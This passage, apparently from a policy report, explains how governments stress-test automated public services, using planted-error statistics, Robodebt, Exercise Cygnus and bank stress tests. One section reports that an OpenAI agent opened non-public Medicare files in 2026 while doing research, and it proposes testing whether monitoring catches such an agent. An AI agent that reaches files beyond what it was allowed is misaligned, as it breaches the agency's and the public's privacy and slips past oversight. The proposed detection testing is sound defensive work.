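In a tabletop exercise, somebody describes a developing emergency to a room of managers and asks what each of them would do. It takes an afternoon and costs very little. It may reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to switch to paper, or that the emergency telephone list is stored on the server that has failed in the scenario. It can't show whether the backup starts or how fast a caseworker can decide a claim by hand, because nobody tries either one.

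To test the equipment with a live switch, technicians turn off the main system and run real work on the backup. This soon exposes expired passwords, missing files and a lack of capacity. The timing matters, because a backup that can handle the load at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may fail on the busiest day of the month. A live switch can't expose a mistake that both systems share. Britain's two flight-planning systems would probably have passed this test on any day before August 2023, because both worked until they received a flight plan with two waypoints called DVL.

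In a simulated attack, the agency hires people to break into its systems with the methods real intruders use. It should record separately whether the testers got in and how long its staff took to notice. If the testers fail, the agency learns only that these people found no way in during the days they had. It also learns less if security staff know the date, because they will watch their screens more closely than usual.

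Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. Netflix made it well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random. An agency might disconnect a server, slow the traffic between two offices or feed a program a damaged file, and see how far the failure spreads. The FAA had assumed that a fault at a remote site in Arkansas would have little effect elsewhere, and fault injection on a copy of the network could have tested that assumption.

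This technique finds only the faults that somebody thinks of injecting, but a tester who looks for odd cases can find a failure with far fewer tests than one who uses ordinary data. The British flight-planning program failed on roughly 1 in 15 million plans, so a tester would have to run about 45 million ordinary plans for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A tester who thought of giving two points the same code might need only a handful.

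Replay suits an agency that is about to change its software. The agency runs old claims through the new program and compares the results with the original decisions. Suppose 150 of 10,000 claims come out differently, and staff examine those 150 and find that the new program is wrong in 90 and the original decision in the other 60. If the program uses a language model, staff should run each claim several times, because the answer may vary between runs.

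The two programs can agree and both be wrong. After the Australian law on job seekers changed from "must" to "may", a replacement program with the old rule would have reproduced the unlawful automatic cancellations perfectly. To find that kind of error, lawyers have to decide a sample of cases afresh under the current law. A replay also leaves out everyone who never applied or who gave up halfway through the form.

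To test its reviewers, an agency can plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Because the testers know the right answers in advance, they can measure the detection rate, but only for the kinds of error they planted.

### What 120 out of 200 means

Suppose a tester plants 200 errors and staff find 120. The detection rate is 120 ÷ 200 = 60 per cent. A different 200 errors would have given a slightly different figure, so the agency needs to know how far chance could have moved the result. For a detection rate p and n planted errors, the usual approximation is a 95 per cent interval of

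p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Here the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.035, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.068. The interval therefore runs from about 53 to 67 per cent. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Errors planted | Errors found | Detection rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
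| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 800 | 480 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many planted errors, and someone has to invent each one. The interval is also too narrow if a few people did most of the checking. If ten reviewers each saw 20 planted errors and two of them were having a bad week, the 200 results are less informative than 200 independent ones would be, so spreading the errors over many reviewers is better.

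The agency can also estimate how many real mistakes its staff are missing. Suppose staff found 90 real mistakes in the same batch. If they catch real mistakes at the same 60 per cent rate as planted ones, there were about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150, and they missed 60. The two ends of the interval give a range of 45 to 79 missed, before allowing for chance in the number of real mistakes found. But testers often plant mistakes that are easier to see than real ones. If staff caught only 30 per cent of the real mistakes, there were 300 and they missed 210.

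An average of 60 per cent can hide a serious weakness. Imagine that the 200 errors were of these kinds:

| Kind of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Missing document | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Wrong legal rule | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The reviewers are good at catching arithmetic errors but miss nearly all wrong rules, the type of error that did most of the harm in Australia. They caught only three of these, too few for the simple formula, which gives a lower limit below zero. A more exact method puts the true detection rate for wrong rules between 2 and 20 per cent, which is poor even at the upper end.

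The tester must also count how many correct files the staff flag, because a reviewer who rejects every file will find all 200 planted errors but stop the office from approving anything.

### A full test of the fictional agency

The fictional agency that decides 20,000 claims a day could use all this in a single programme of tests. It should start with a short list of its essential duties: paying existing claimants, getting emergency money to new ones, letting people register a claim, and deciding claims according to the law. The list should leave out work that can wait, such as answering general questions about pensions.

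Each duty needs a tolerance. No regular payment may arrive more than a day late, and nobody in urgent need may wait more than 24 hours for emergency money. Anyone must be able to register the date of a claim on the day they try, even if only by telephone. For lawful decisions, the agency also limits the number of people affected, because a time limit alone would treat a faulty rule that affects three people a week the same as one that affects thousands. No error may lead to more than 800 wrong refusals before somebody stops it.

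It then writes down what would count as a pass in an outage, a silent failure and the withdrawal of a supplier:

| What the agency measures | Outage | Silent failure | Supplier withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 15 minutes | 3 working days | 1 hour |
| Time to stop the fault or switch to the fallback | 10 hours | 1 working day | 4 hours |
| People unpaid or wrongly refused | Nobody in urgent need after 24 hours | 800 at most | Nobody |
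| Backlog | Cleared within 14 days of the restart | Every affected claim decided again within 10 days | No more than one day's documents |

Detection time runs from the first wrong or missing result until a member of staff reports it. Stopping time runs from that report until the last wrong decision, or until the fallback is working. Without these definitions, a manager can start counting at the first meeting about the problem and leave out the delay before it.

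In an outage test, the test director tells managers at ten o'clock on a busy Tuesday that the decision software has stopped. Technicians who know about the test keep promising that a repair is an hour away. The director wants to see whether anyone orders the switch to paper within ten hours despite these promises.

To find out how fast people decide claims by hand, the agency can give 1,000 new claims, a twentieth of the day's total, to 25 of its 500 trained caseworkers. The software goes on deciding the same claims, so people are still paid on time. The plan assumes that the 25 caseworkers will together decide 300 claims a day. If they decide only 200, the agency has to plan for a bigger backlog. Testers also phone the agency as fictional claimants with no money for food, and check whether a payment reaches a test bank account within 24 hours.

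To simulate a silent failure, engineers enter an earnings limit of 1,200 where the law says 1,250, but only in a copy of the software. The copy receives the same claims as the real system and wrongly refuses 1 in 100, or 200 a day. Reviewers get a random sample of 100 of its decisions each day and don't know that anything is unusual.

This error is a wrong legal rule, and reviewers caught only 7.5 per cent of the planted errors of that kind. At that rate, a reviewer has a 0.01 × 0.075 = 0.075 per cent chance of catching it in any given file, so the chance that somebody catches it within three days, in 300 files, is 1 − 0.99925³⁰⁰, or about 20 per cent. An agency that used its average catch rate of 60 per cent would overestimate that chance at about 84 per cent.

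Suppose the reviewers are lucky and report the error on the third day. The only manager who can suspend the program asks for legal advice, and the copy runs for another four days. By then it has produced 7 × 200 = 1,400 wrong refusals, and the agency has failed the test. If the manager had stopped it one day after the report, the total would have been 800. More reviewers would have done little to shorten the four days between the report and the suspension, which were the longest part of the delay.

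The supplier withdrawal exercise tests how the agency copes with losing the outside company's language model that it uses to read claimants' uploaded documents. At noon, the director blocks the connection and announces that the company has withdrawn. The service won't return, as it might after an outage, so staff need to switch to the second model and find out what it can't do.

Suppose 4,000 claims a day include uploaded documents and the second model fails to read 15 per cent of them. Staff would have to process the other 600 claims, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each, so the agency would need about seven people for this work every day until it had a better replacement. The agency should also plant known errors among the documents that the second model can read, because the model may process them quickly but get them wrong. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational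 resilience*, contracts for important outsourced work should require both sides to test their contingency plans. An agency will find it easier to get a supplier to agree to this before signing the contract.

The agency must set the pass marks before the test. Once managers know that stopping the program took four days, they can persuade themselves that four days is reasonable for a complex system. British banks' boards have to approve the tolerances, and in a ministry a minister or the most senior official could sign them and file a copy with the auditor. The agency also shouldn't average the results, because a quick recovery from the outage doesn't help the 1,400 people whom the faulty rule would have refused.

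A pass mark for catching planted errors has to allow for chance. If the agency wants to be confident that its staff catch more than 70 per cent of errors, it can require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 70 per cent, which means staff must find at least 152 of the 200 planted errors. A team whose true rate is 76 per cent will then pass only about half the time, while a team whose true rate is 80 per cent will pass about 93 per cent of the time. An agency that finds this too harsh should plant more errors rather than lower the mark after seeing the score.

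Each failure then needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a retest date. The manager who waited for legal advice might be given written authority to suspend the program before taking advice. The agency closes the finding only when somebody has used that authority in a second test, preferably on a Saturday night when the manager is away and the deputy has to act. The second test needs new planted errors, since staff will remember the old ones. It should also cover nearby parts of the system, because repairs can introduce new faults. In Australia, fixing two bugs in the Targeted Compliance Framework created a third.

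The American bank test included this last step. Supervisors told ten of the 19 companies to raise or improve their capital and then checked whether they had. Six months later, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had done enough.

### Protecting real claimants during a live test

A stress test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, for example by leaving someone without rent money. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* says that banks' scenario testing should not create a material risk of disruption. An agency can avoid that risk and still learn a good deal by testing a copy of the system, as in the silent failure above, where the real system kept deciding claims. While the reviewers check the copy's decisions, a separate small team has to check the real ones.

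A copy can't show some things, such as whether the bank accepts a payment file from the backup. To test those, the agency has to use real payments, but it can begin with very few. If it sends 200 of a day's 20,000 payments through the backup and 2 per cent fail, about four people are affected, and staff can pay them by hand the same afternoon. If the agency had moved all the payments at once, about 400 people would have been affected. At that failure rate, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

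The same sample would probably miss a rarer fault. If the backup fails on 1 payment in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance of including a failure. So the agency widens the test to 1,000 payments and then to 5,000, pausing after each stage to confirm the money has arrived.

Someone outside the test team needs the power to stop the test, and a precise limit for when to do so. For example, the agency might stop the test if more than five real people are still unpaid at 3 p.m., which leaves time to pay them before the banks close. It should keep an emergency fund ready, avoid the week before a public holiday, and tell telephone staff what to do if a caller mentions a missing payment. If the agency can't tell whether the test caused a missed payment, it should pay the person before investigating.

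People who are dying or homeless should not be in the live group. The agency still needs to test how the service would treat them, so it needs trained testers or advice workers to play fictional claimants in those circumstances.

A fictional claim planted for a test could trigger a real payment, or enter a fraud model's training data and distort its results. The agency can keep a sealed list of the fictional identities and use a fixed-rule program to block any payment, debt or referral connected with them, except payments to its own test accounts. When the test ends, two people should separately confirm that every file on the list has been deleted. When replaying past cases, the agency should remove names and keep the records on its own computers, because sending ten years of benefit files to a company for testing would be a privacy breach.

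Staff also deserve some protection. The agency should tell them that it plants errors from time to time, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will hunt for files that look planted and neglect the ordinary ones. The detection rate for planted errors will then improve while the service gets worse.

### Would anyone notice an intruder?

A recent incident in Australia offers a ready-made scenario for testing detection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending opened non-public files in Medicare's statistics portal, which holds aggregate figures on the use of health care. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

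| Event | Date in Australia | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States when the agent got in. The Australian government learned of the access from the company. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

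An agency can test whether its monitoring detects an AI agent opening private files by building a copy of one of its public websites and filling the private part with invented files. It gives the agent an ordinary research question that the public pages don't fully answer. The agent is allowed to try anything within the copy but has no route to any other system. A sensible pass mark would be an alert from the agency's own monitoring within a day of the agent opening the first private file.

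If the agent stays within the rules during the test, the monitoring hasn't been tested, so a human tester should then open the files deliberately. The agency also needs to have someone outside send a warning to the published address for security reports, and measure how long it takes to reach a person who can close the website. If 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI had made a record, even a perfectly honest supplier would have been slow to warn the agency.

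### Following a bad scheme through the law

An agency can pass every technical test and still leave a wronged claimant with no way to get redress. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) uses a thought experiment to test whether Australia's reforms since the royal commission would cope with another bad scheme. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, so that the fault might be a mathematical or factual error. He follows it through the institutions meant to put it right, and also asks how the system would cope if the scheme ran on machine learning or a language model.

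Robodebt finally stopped because it was illegal and the case reached a court. A scheme that is wrong but lawful might never lose in court. Carney doubts that either imagined scheme would have ended under the pre-reform institutions without a change of government.

He first asks how claimants would find out that a computer was involved. They might learn that the department uses automation, but how it works could stay secret, particularly if ministers discussed it in cabinet papers. A freedom-of-information request helps only someone who already suspects something.

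The individual appeal comes next. A claimant must go through an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days, before she can take her case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is free for social security claimants. Carney calculated that about 1 in 2,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 false debts, or roughly 400, reached external review.

Even that count was hard to produce. Nobody had labelled Robodebt cases in the files, so staff had to read through them looking for earnings that were suspiciously identical every fortnight. This work was not feasible for internal reviews, and the number remains unknown. The fictional agency could easily add a check for this problem to its test. Each decision should record the version of the program that made it, and the director can ask for a list of everyone affected by one rule and see whether it arrives within a day.

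Carney then asks whether one person's success would help anyone else. Around 210 tribunal rulings went against Robodebt, and the government appealed none of them, which kept the reasons out of public view. The reforms have made this tactic much harder by letting the tribunal publish important rulings. The tribunal's president can now report a systemic problem to ministers, department heads and the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body. The department then has three months to say what it has done. The tribunal made its first such referral in December 2024, about how income was matched to benefit periods, and the council declined to open an inquiry.

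Carney's final step is to ask whether exposure would lead to a remedy. The record is mixed. Australian officials fairly promptly suspended debt recovery affected by the 2024 ruling and eventually paused the unlawful benefit cancellations. The British government faced a similar problem with the timing of earnings in Universal Credit but refused to rebuild the system because of the cost. Carney calls the overall result "worrying". He thinks the reforms have restored a reasonable route for individual complaints but may do too little about errors that affect everyone.

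Robodebt's speed shows why. At its height it raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year. If the first claimant to complain waited the full 49 days for an internal review, the scheme would have raised another 140,000 debts before she could apply to the tribunal. Assuming, unrealistically, that the tribunal ruled and referred the problem on the same day, the department's three months would add about 260,000 more. The scheme could therefore raise some 400,000 false debts even if every protection worked on time.

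Carney's thought experiment is limited because he chose the scheme and judged the responses himself, and a determined journalist or a nervous minister might end a real scheme sooner than he expects. But a government could run much of his test for real. It could give a legal advice centre the file of a fictional woman with a false debt, tell the department, the tribunal and the ombudsman that such a file will arrive at some point in the year, and let her complain. It would then record how many other people would have received the same false debt by the time someone with the power to stop the program heard about hers.

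## What have stress tests found, and did governments act?

Governments have run large emergency exercises for decades, and in a few cases a real emergency soon followed and showed which faults they had fixed. Britain's preparations for a pandemic are the best documented, because a public inquiry later examined them. These exercises had little to do with software, but they show whether officials fix the faults that a test exposes.

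### Cygnus, and what was ready when Covid came

More than 950 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They had to manage the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report, completed in 2017, drew 22 lessons and judged Britain's preparations "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals and care homes would have struggled to find enough staff and beds, and nobody had an overview of how the organisations' plans fitted together.

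Covid arrived a little over three years later. By then, officials had drafted emergency legislation, which ministers drew on for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Much of the other work had stalled, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The Covid inquiry heard that only 8 of the 22 recommendations were complete when the pandemic began. Outsiders could hardly press for the rest because the government didn't publish the report until October 2020, after a leak and a legal challenge.

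Even if the government had completed all 22, Britain would still have had a plan for the wrong disease. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that planners had based their worst case on influenza. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled an official estimate that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in Britain, where about 211,000 had died by the time he spoke.

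In February 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus, in a smaller exercise called Alice. They recommended work on contact tracing, protective equipment and the choice between quarantine and self-isolation, all of which became urgent in 2020. The public didn't see their report until 2021.

In July 2024 the inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, was slightly less critical in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). She said the government had adapted its flu plan quickly but had to catch up wherever Covid behaved differently from flu. She also said that governments are generally much better at responding to emergencies than at preparing for them. Cygnus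 fits that description, because participants in the three-day exercise found serious weaknesses that the government then had three years to fix.

### Pegasus and its promised report

The inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months of each. Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first big test of whether the government had changed its habits. It simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus rather than influenza. Ministers, officials, the devolved governments and local emergency bodies worked through the stages of the outbreak over three separate days.

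A minister, Baroness Anderson, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four surveys with 2,000 members of the public. A fourth phase, on recovery, was to follow in the summer.

The government used some of the results quickly. According to the Cabinet Office, the initial findings informed a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, and planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. But the government aimed to deliver the full report only in winter 2026, about a year after the three main days. Counted from the end of the summer phase, the delay is shorter but probably still exceeds three months. Until the report appears, outsiders can't tell which weaknesses the participants found or whether the strategy deals with them.

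Peers raised two problems that a report alone won't solve. Lord Scriven said local bodies now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. Baroness Finn pointed out that Pegasus gave everyone weeks to rest between phases, which a real pandemic would not. Anderson replied that one purpose of exercises is to make sure people know each other, as they often did not during Covid.

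### Germany loses its computers, and Singapore tests its public

German officials have rehearsed a scenario closer to the failure of automated services. On 27 and 28 September 2023, crisis teams from federal ministries and the states took part in LÜKEX 23, an exercise in which a simulated cyberattack disabled the government's own computers. Ministries usually practise helping other people in an emergency, but here they had to decide which of their own duties to continue and how to communicate without their normal networks. The organisers concluded that public bodies need plans for continuing their own work as well as for protecting everybody else.

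A month later, on 30 October, criminals carried out a real attack, encrypting systems at Südwestfalen-IT, which runs computers for more than 70 municipalities in western Germany. Town halls lost many of their services, some of them for months. LÜKEX had rehearsed the right kind of emergency, but mainly with federal and state officials, a level or two above the people who had to deal with this one. A month was also too short to fix any weaknesses the exercise exposed, so it should be neither credited nor blamed for the response.

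An earlier exercise in the same series left more time to act. In November 2018, German officials rehearsed a winter gas shortage in the south of the country. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany still bought about half its imported gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied gas by ship. An exercise can also reveal weaknesses that its participants have no power to fix. The German officials had practised sharing out scarce gas but had no authority to decide where the country bought it.

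Singapore's Exercise SG Ready, first held in February 2024, asks schools, businesses and community groups to practise coping with disruptions such as power cuts. Participating employers also send their staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Most published accounts describe who took part and what they did. The share of people who click on a fake email is a useful measure, but there is no equivalent for households that rehearse a blackout. To find out whether the exercise helps, researchers would have to compare participants with similar people who didn't take part, preferably in an unannounced test.

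### Britain inspects its own systems

Since 2023, a scheme called GovAssure has required British government departments to assess their most important computer systems against a common security framework and let outside reviewers check their answers. This is an inspection, not a stress test. Reviewers can ask whether a recovery plan exists and when staff last tried it, but nobody switches the system off to see what happens.

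In *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025), the NAO reported that independent reviewers had found significant gaps in 58 critical systems. Departments also used at least 228 old "legacy" systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cyber-security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

The government responded a year later with an action plan and more than £210 million for a central cyber unit. In April 2026, Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in that unit, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the first two years of GovAssure had shown widespread weakness in the basics, including tracking equipment, monitoring for intruders and planning a response (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said it had also been unclear who in government was responsible for cyber risks. The plan is meant to settle who is responsible,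 but only later reviews of the same systems can show whether they have improved.

Oliver Neuberger of the consultancy Accenture told the same hearing that he had seen organisations discover only after an attack that their backups had stopped working some time before. A technician would find this fault in minutes by trying to restore one file, but an inspector reading the backup policy would miss it. Neuberger also said that boardroom exercises help, but that staff need to rehearse decisions they may have to make at three in the morning.

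### The Lords report, and a claim made ten days later

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which had heard this evidence, published its conclusions in *Are we ready?* (2026) on 16 November 2026. It said the government appeared complacent and its plans were largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time. A cyberattack might cause a power cut, which would stop transport and then empty the shops, but few plans cover that whole sequence. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) quotes this example from the committee's chairwoman, Baroness Coussins.

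The committee wants a statutory duty on public and private organisations to run routine stress tests. Raj (2026), in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, lists food, energy, water and pharmaceuticals among the sectors the duty would cover. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) adds that the tests should run across sectors and that the government should regularly test its backup communications. The committee was also worried about war, when civilian bodies would have to support the armed forces while keeping public services running. It found the arrangements for this "not sufficiently defined or tested", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *The civilian authorities will have to support the military*.

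This judgement is based mainly on testimony. The committee took evidence for months and ran one simulation, but it didn't measure how many plans would fail. Its criticism is still consistent with the GovAssure results and with Cygnus. In both of those cases the government already knew about the weaknesses, so a duty to test would address only part of the problem. The duty would do more if it also required organisations to publish what they found, where security allows, and to repeat the test after the repairs.

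The Cabinet Office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations. It also pointed to its investment in pandemic security and a large home-defence exercise planned for 2027, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Britain is dangerously exposed*. Such a reply may commit ministers to little. After an earlier Lords report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the UK Government agreed with the report's "spirit", accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others. Five years later, another Lords committee still found the country underprepared.

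Ten days after the new report, the Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down because of a cyberattack and described its contingency plans as "well-rehearsed". The quick shutdown supports that claim. So do the hundreds of extra staff on the telephones by the Monday, since moving that many people over a weekend would be hard without some preparation.

Other evidence is less favourable. Regular payments continued partly because the department usually prepares them several days ahead, which protects claimants whether or not anyone has rehearsed. A good rehearsal in a jobcentre should also have exposed the security-check problem that the staff union reported.

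The department gave no date, scenario or result for any rehearsal, so the claim may be true, but nobody outside can check it. The department could safely publish the date of its last exercise, how long staff took to open the telephone lines, and how many of the faults they found were later confirmed fixed by a second test. It would have good reason to withhold a list of unrepaired faults, which could help attackers. Brunton-Spall told the Lords that the government generally keeps the details of cyberattacks secret for the same reason.

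### What banks did when supervisors tested them

Researchers know far more about bank stress tests, because supervisors have repeated them since 2009 and published much of the data. At the large American banks tested, common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, rose from about 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 per cent a decade later. International capital rules also became stricter, so stress tests were only one cause of the rise.

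A European exercise in 2011 came closer to an experiment. Supervisors told selected banks to hold more capital, starting with the largest in each country and working down until they had covered half of its banking market. So a bank could be selected in one country while a bank of the same size in another was not. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues (2019) compared such banks in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*. The selected banks raised their capital ratios, mainly by cutting lending and other risky assets rather than by raising new capital.

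American banks also lent more cautiously. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Cortés, Demyanyk, Li and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the tests made fewer loans to risky small businesses and charged more for them. Total lending to small businesses didn't fall, because smaller banks outside the tests took over some of the customers. This might be a good result, but it moved some of the risk to untested banks. Risk could shift in a similar way at a benefits agency if it tested its payments carefully and managers moved experienced staff there from appeals.

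The tests become less useful if banks can predict them. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* that one year's projected losses largely predicted the next year's. Cornett, Minnick, Schorno and colleagues (2020) found in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter when a test began and let them fall afterwards.

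The worst case involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator published its stress-test model in full, then left the main equations unchanged while mortgages became much riskier. The companies kept passing the test until 2008, when the government had to rescue them. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) attributes much of the test's failure to the outdated model.

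A secret test can still miss a risk that its scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario in 2022 had assumed very low rates, and the bank was not yet subject to the test.

Banks argue that a secret model is unfair because its results help determine how much capital they must hold, and they can't challenge errors they can't see. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on its scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed this because he thought banks would learn to game the test. Both arguments are reasonable, but a ministry can avoid most of the dilemma by publishing the duties it will test and the pass marks, while keeping the date and the planted errors secret.

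### Should British finance have a stress test for AI?

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. More than three-quarters of financial firms were already using it. The committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers and supervises markets, run AI-specific stress tests.

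One argument against a separate test is that existing rules already cover much of what it would check. A bank must stay within its impact tolerances whatever causes the disruption, so it should already be able to cope if it loses its AI supplier. A separate test could also become outdated quickly. A scenario written around chatbots in 2024 would not have covered agents that make payments.

The better argument for such a test is that many firms using AI may react to a shock in the same way. Suppose ten lenders use models that respond similarly to bad economic news. Each might pass its own test by planning to sell the same bonds, but if all ten sell on the same morning, the price collapses. Testing one firm at a time would miss this. The supervisors would have to give every firm the same shock, collect their responses and work out the combined effect, which they could do as part of a broader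 exercise.

The committee can require a reply but can't order either regulator to run a test, so its proposal is a recommendation. The binding requirement on firms is still the general one about impact tolerances.

### Are some plans just for show?

The American sociologist Lee Clarke made a more basic criticism in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called some emergency plans "fantasy documents" because they promise control over events that nobody knows how to control. His examples include plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war and to clean up enormous oil spills. The planners had almost no relevant experience, so they based their plans on events that looked similar. They might treat a nuclear evacuation as a larger hurricane evacuation, although drivers would behave differently if they feared radiation.

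Clarke thought such plans mainly serve to reassure the public and regulators. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had an approved plan for a very large spill, but nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from one that size. In Clarke's sense, a plan is a fantasy if the people who wrote it had no good reason to believe it would work, so a plan can fail without being one.

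This description fits official confidence in the years after Cygnus better than it fits the exercise itself, whose participants said plainly that the plans were inadequate. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot recalled a senior official telling his committee that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. The government had kept its own evidence to the contrary private.

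Exercises can also be for show. The UK Resilience Academy's *Wargaming in a Resilience Context* says they too often follow a script that nobody wants to challenge, because pointing out a flaw feels like a personal criticism. The academy recommends borrowing from military wargames, in which participants have limited resources and bad decisions have consequences. If the script assumes that the backup starts at noon, participants can finish the exercise satisfied without learning whether it would.

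Defenders of exercises reply, as Baroness Anderson did about Pegasus, that people who have rehearsed together will work together better in an emergency, even one completely different from the rehearsal. For example, on 11 September 2001, New York lost its emergency operations centre, which was in a building next to the twin towers. Within days, officials set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier, where useful equipment was already in place for an upcoming exercise on biological terrorism. *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2003) describes how the staff also drew on earlier exercises and existing relationships.

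Britain's experience is more mixed. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, health workers who had taken part in exercises reported feeling better prepared, according to *The Role of Emergency Preparedness Exercises in the Response to a Mass Casualty Terrorist Incident* (Skryabina, Betts, Reedy and colleagues, 2020). But the response to one of those attacks, at the Manchester Arena, repeated a failure that an exercise had exposed a year earlier and the police had not fixed. The police officer coordinating the first response was overwhelmed, and the emergency services didn't communicate properly, although the people involved had rehearsed together.

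Good relationships also help less with a silent failure. The two Australian agencies behind the unlawful benefit cancellations had met to discuss the change in the law, but neither caught the error. Relationships also weaken as people change jobs, so Lord Scriven's point about keeping trained staff matters.

### How little anyone has measured

Most evidence about exercises comes from asking participants whether they found them useful. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017), a research review by Skryabina, Reedy, Amlôt and colleagues, found that exercises tend to increase participants' knowledge and confidence. Far less is known about whether they improve the response to a real emergency. Severe emergencies are rare, and researchers can't observe how the same country would have responded with different preparation, such as how the UK would have handled 2020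 if it had acted on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

Smaller drills are easier to study, and the results can be disappointing. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested simulated phishing emails, like those in Singapore's exercise, on about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* reports that employees who received training after clicking did only about 2 percentage points better than those who received none. Most people would have expected a larger effect, which is a reason to be cautious about guessing how well other exercises work when nobody has tested them this way.

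A government could run a controlled trial of larger exercises without denying them to anyone. England has 38 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health bodies. The government could draw lots to choose 19 to hold an exercise this year, with the other 19 holding theirs next year. Before the second group begins, the government would give all 38 the same surprise test, such as paying emergency money to fictional claimants during an outage.

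Even this trial could miss a real benefit if it recorded only passes and failures. Suppose 13 of the 19 forums that had held the exercise pass, compared with 8 of the others. The difference is 26 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about −4 to 57, so chance could explain it. The government would learn more by recording how many hours each forum took to get money to the claimants, because the exercise could make a forum faster even if it still narrowly failed. It could also test the forums again a year later to see how much of any benefit had lasted.

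## What does the law require, and is it obeyed?

The legal duties that matter most when an automated public service fails are to test the system before use, keep a backup, let a person override it, and stop it if it goes wrong. The European Union, Canada and the United States each impose some of these duties on public bodies. Australia's government accepted the need for a law after Robodebt but hasn't passed one, and Britain relies mainly on data-protection law.

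### Europe: a stop button from December 2027

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, such as healthcare, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The list also covers AI that assesses asylum applications, sorts emergency calls, marks students' work, or helps to keep road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity safe. A tool that only does preparatory work, such as checking that a file is complete, can be exempt from the high-risk label unless it profiles people. The company that makes the tool initially decides whether the exception applies.

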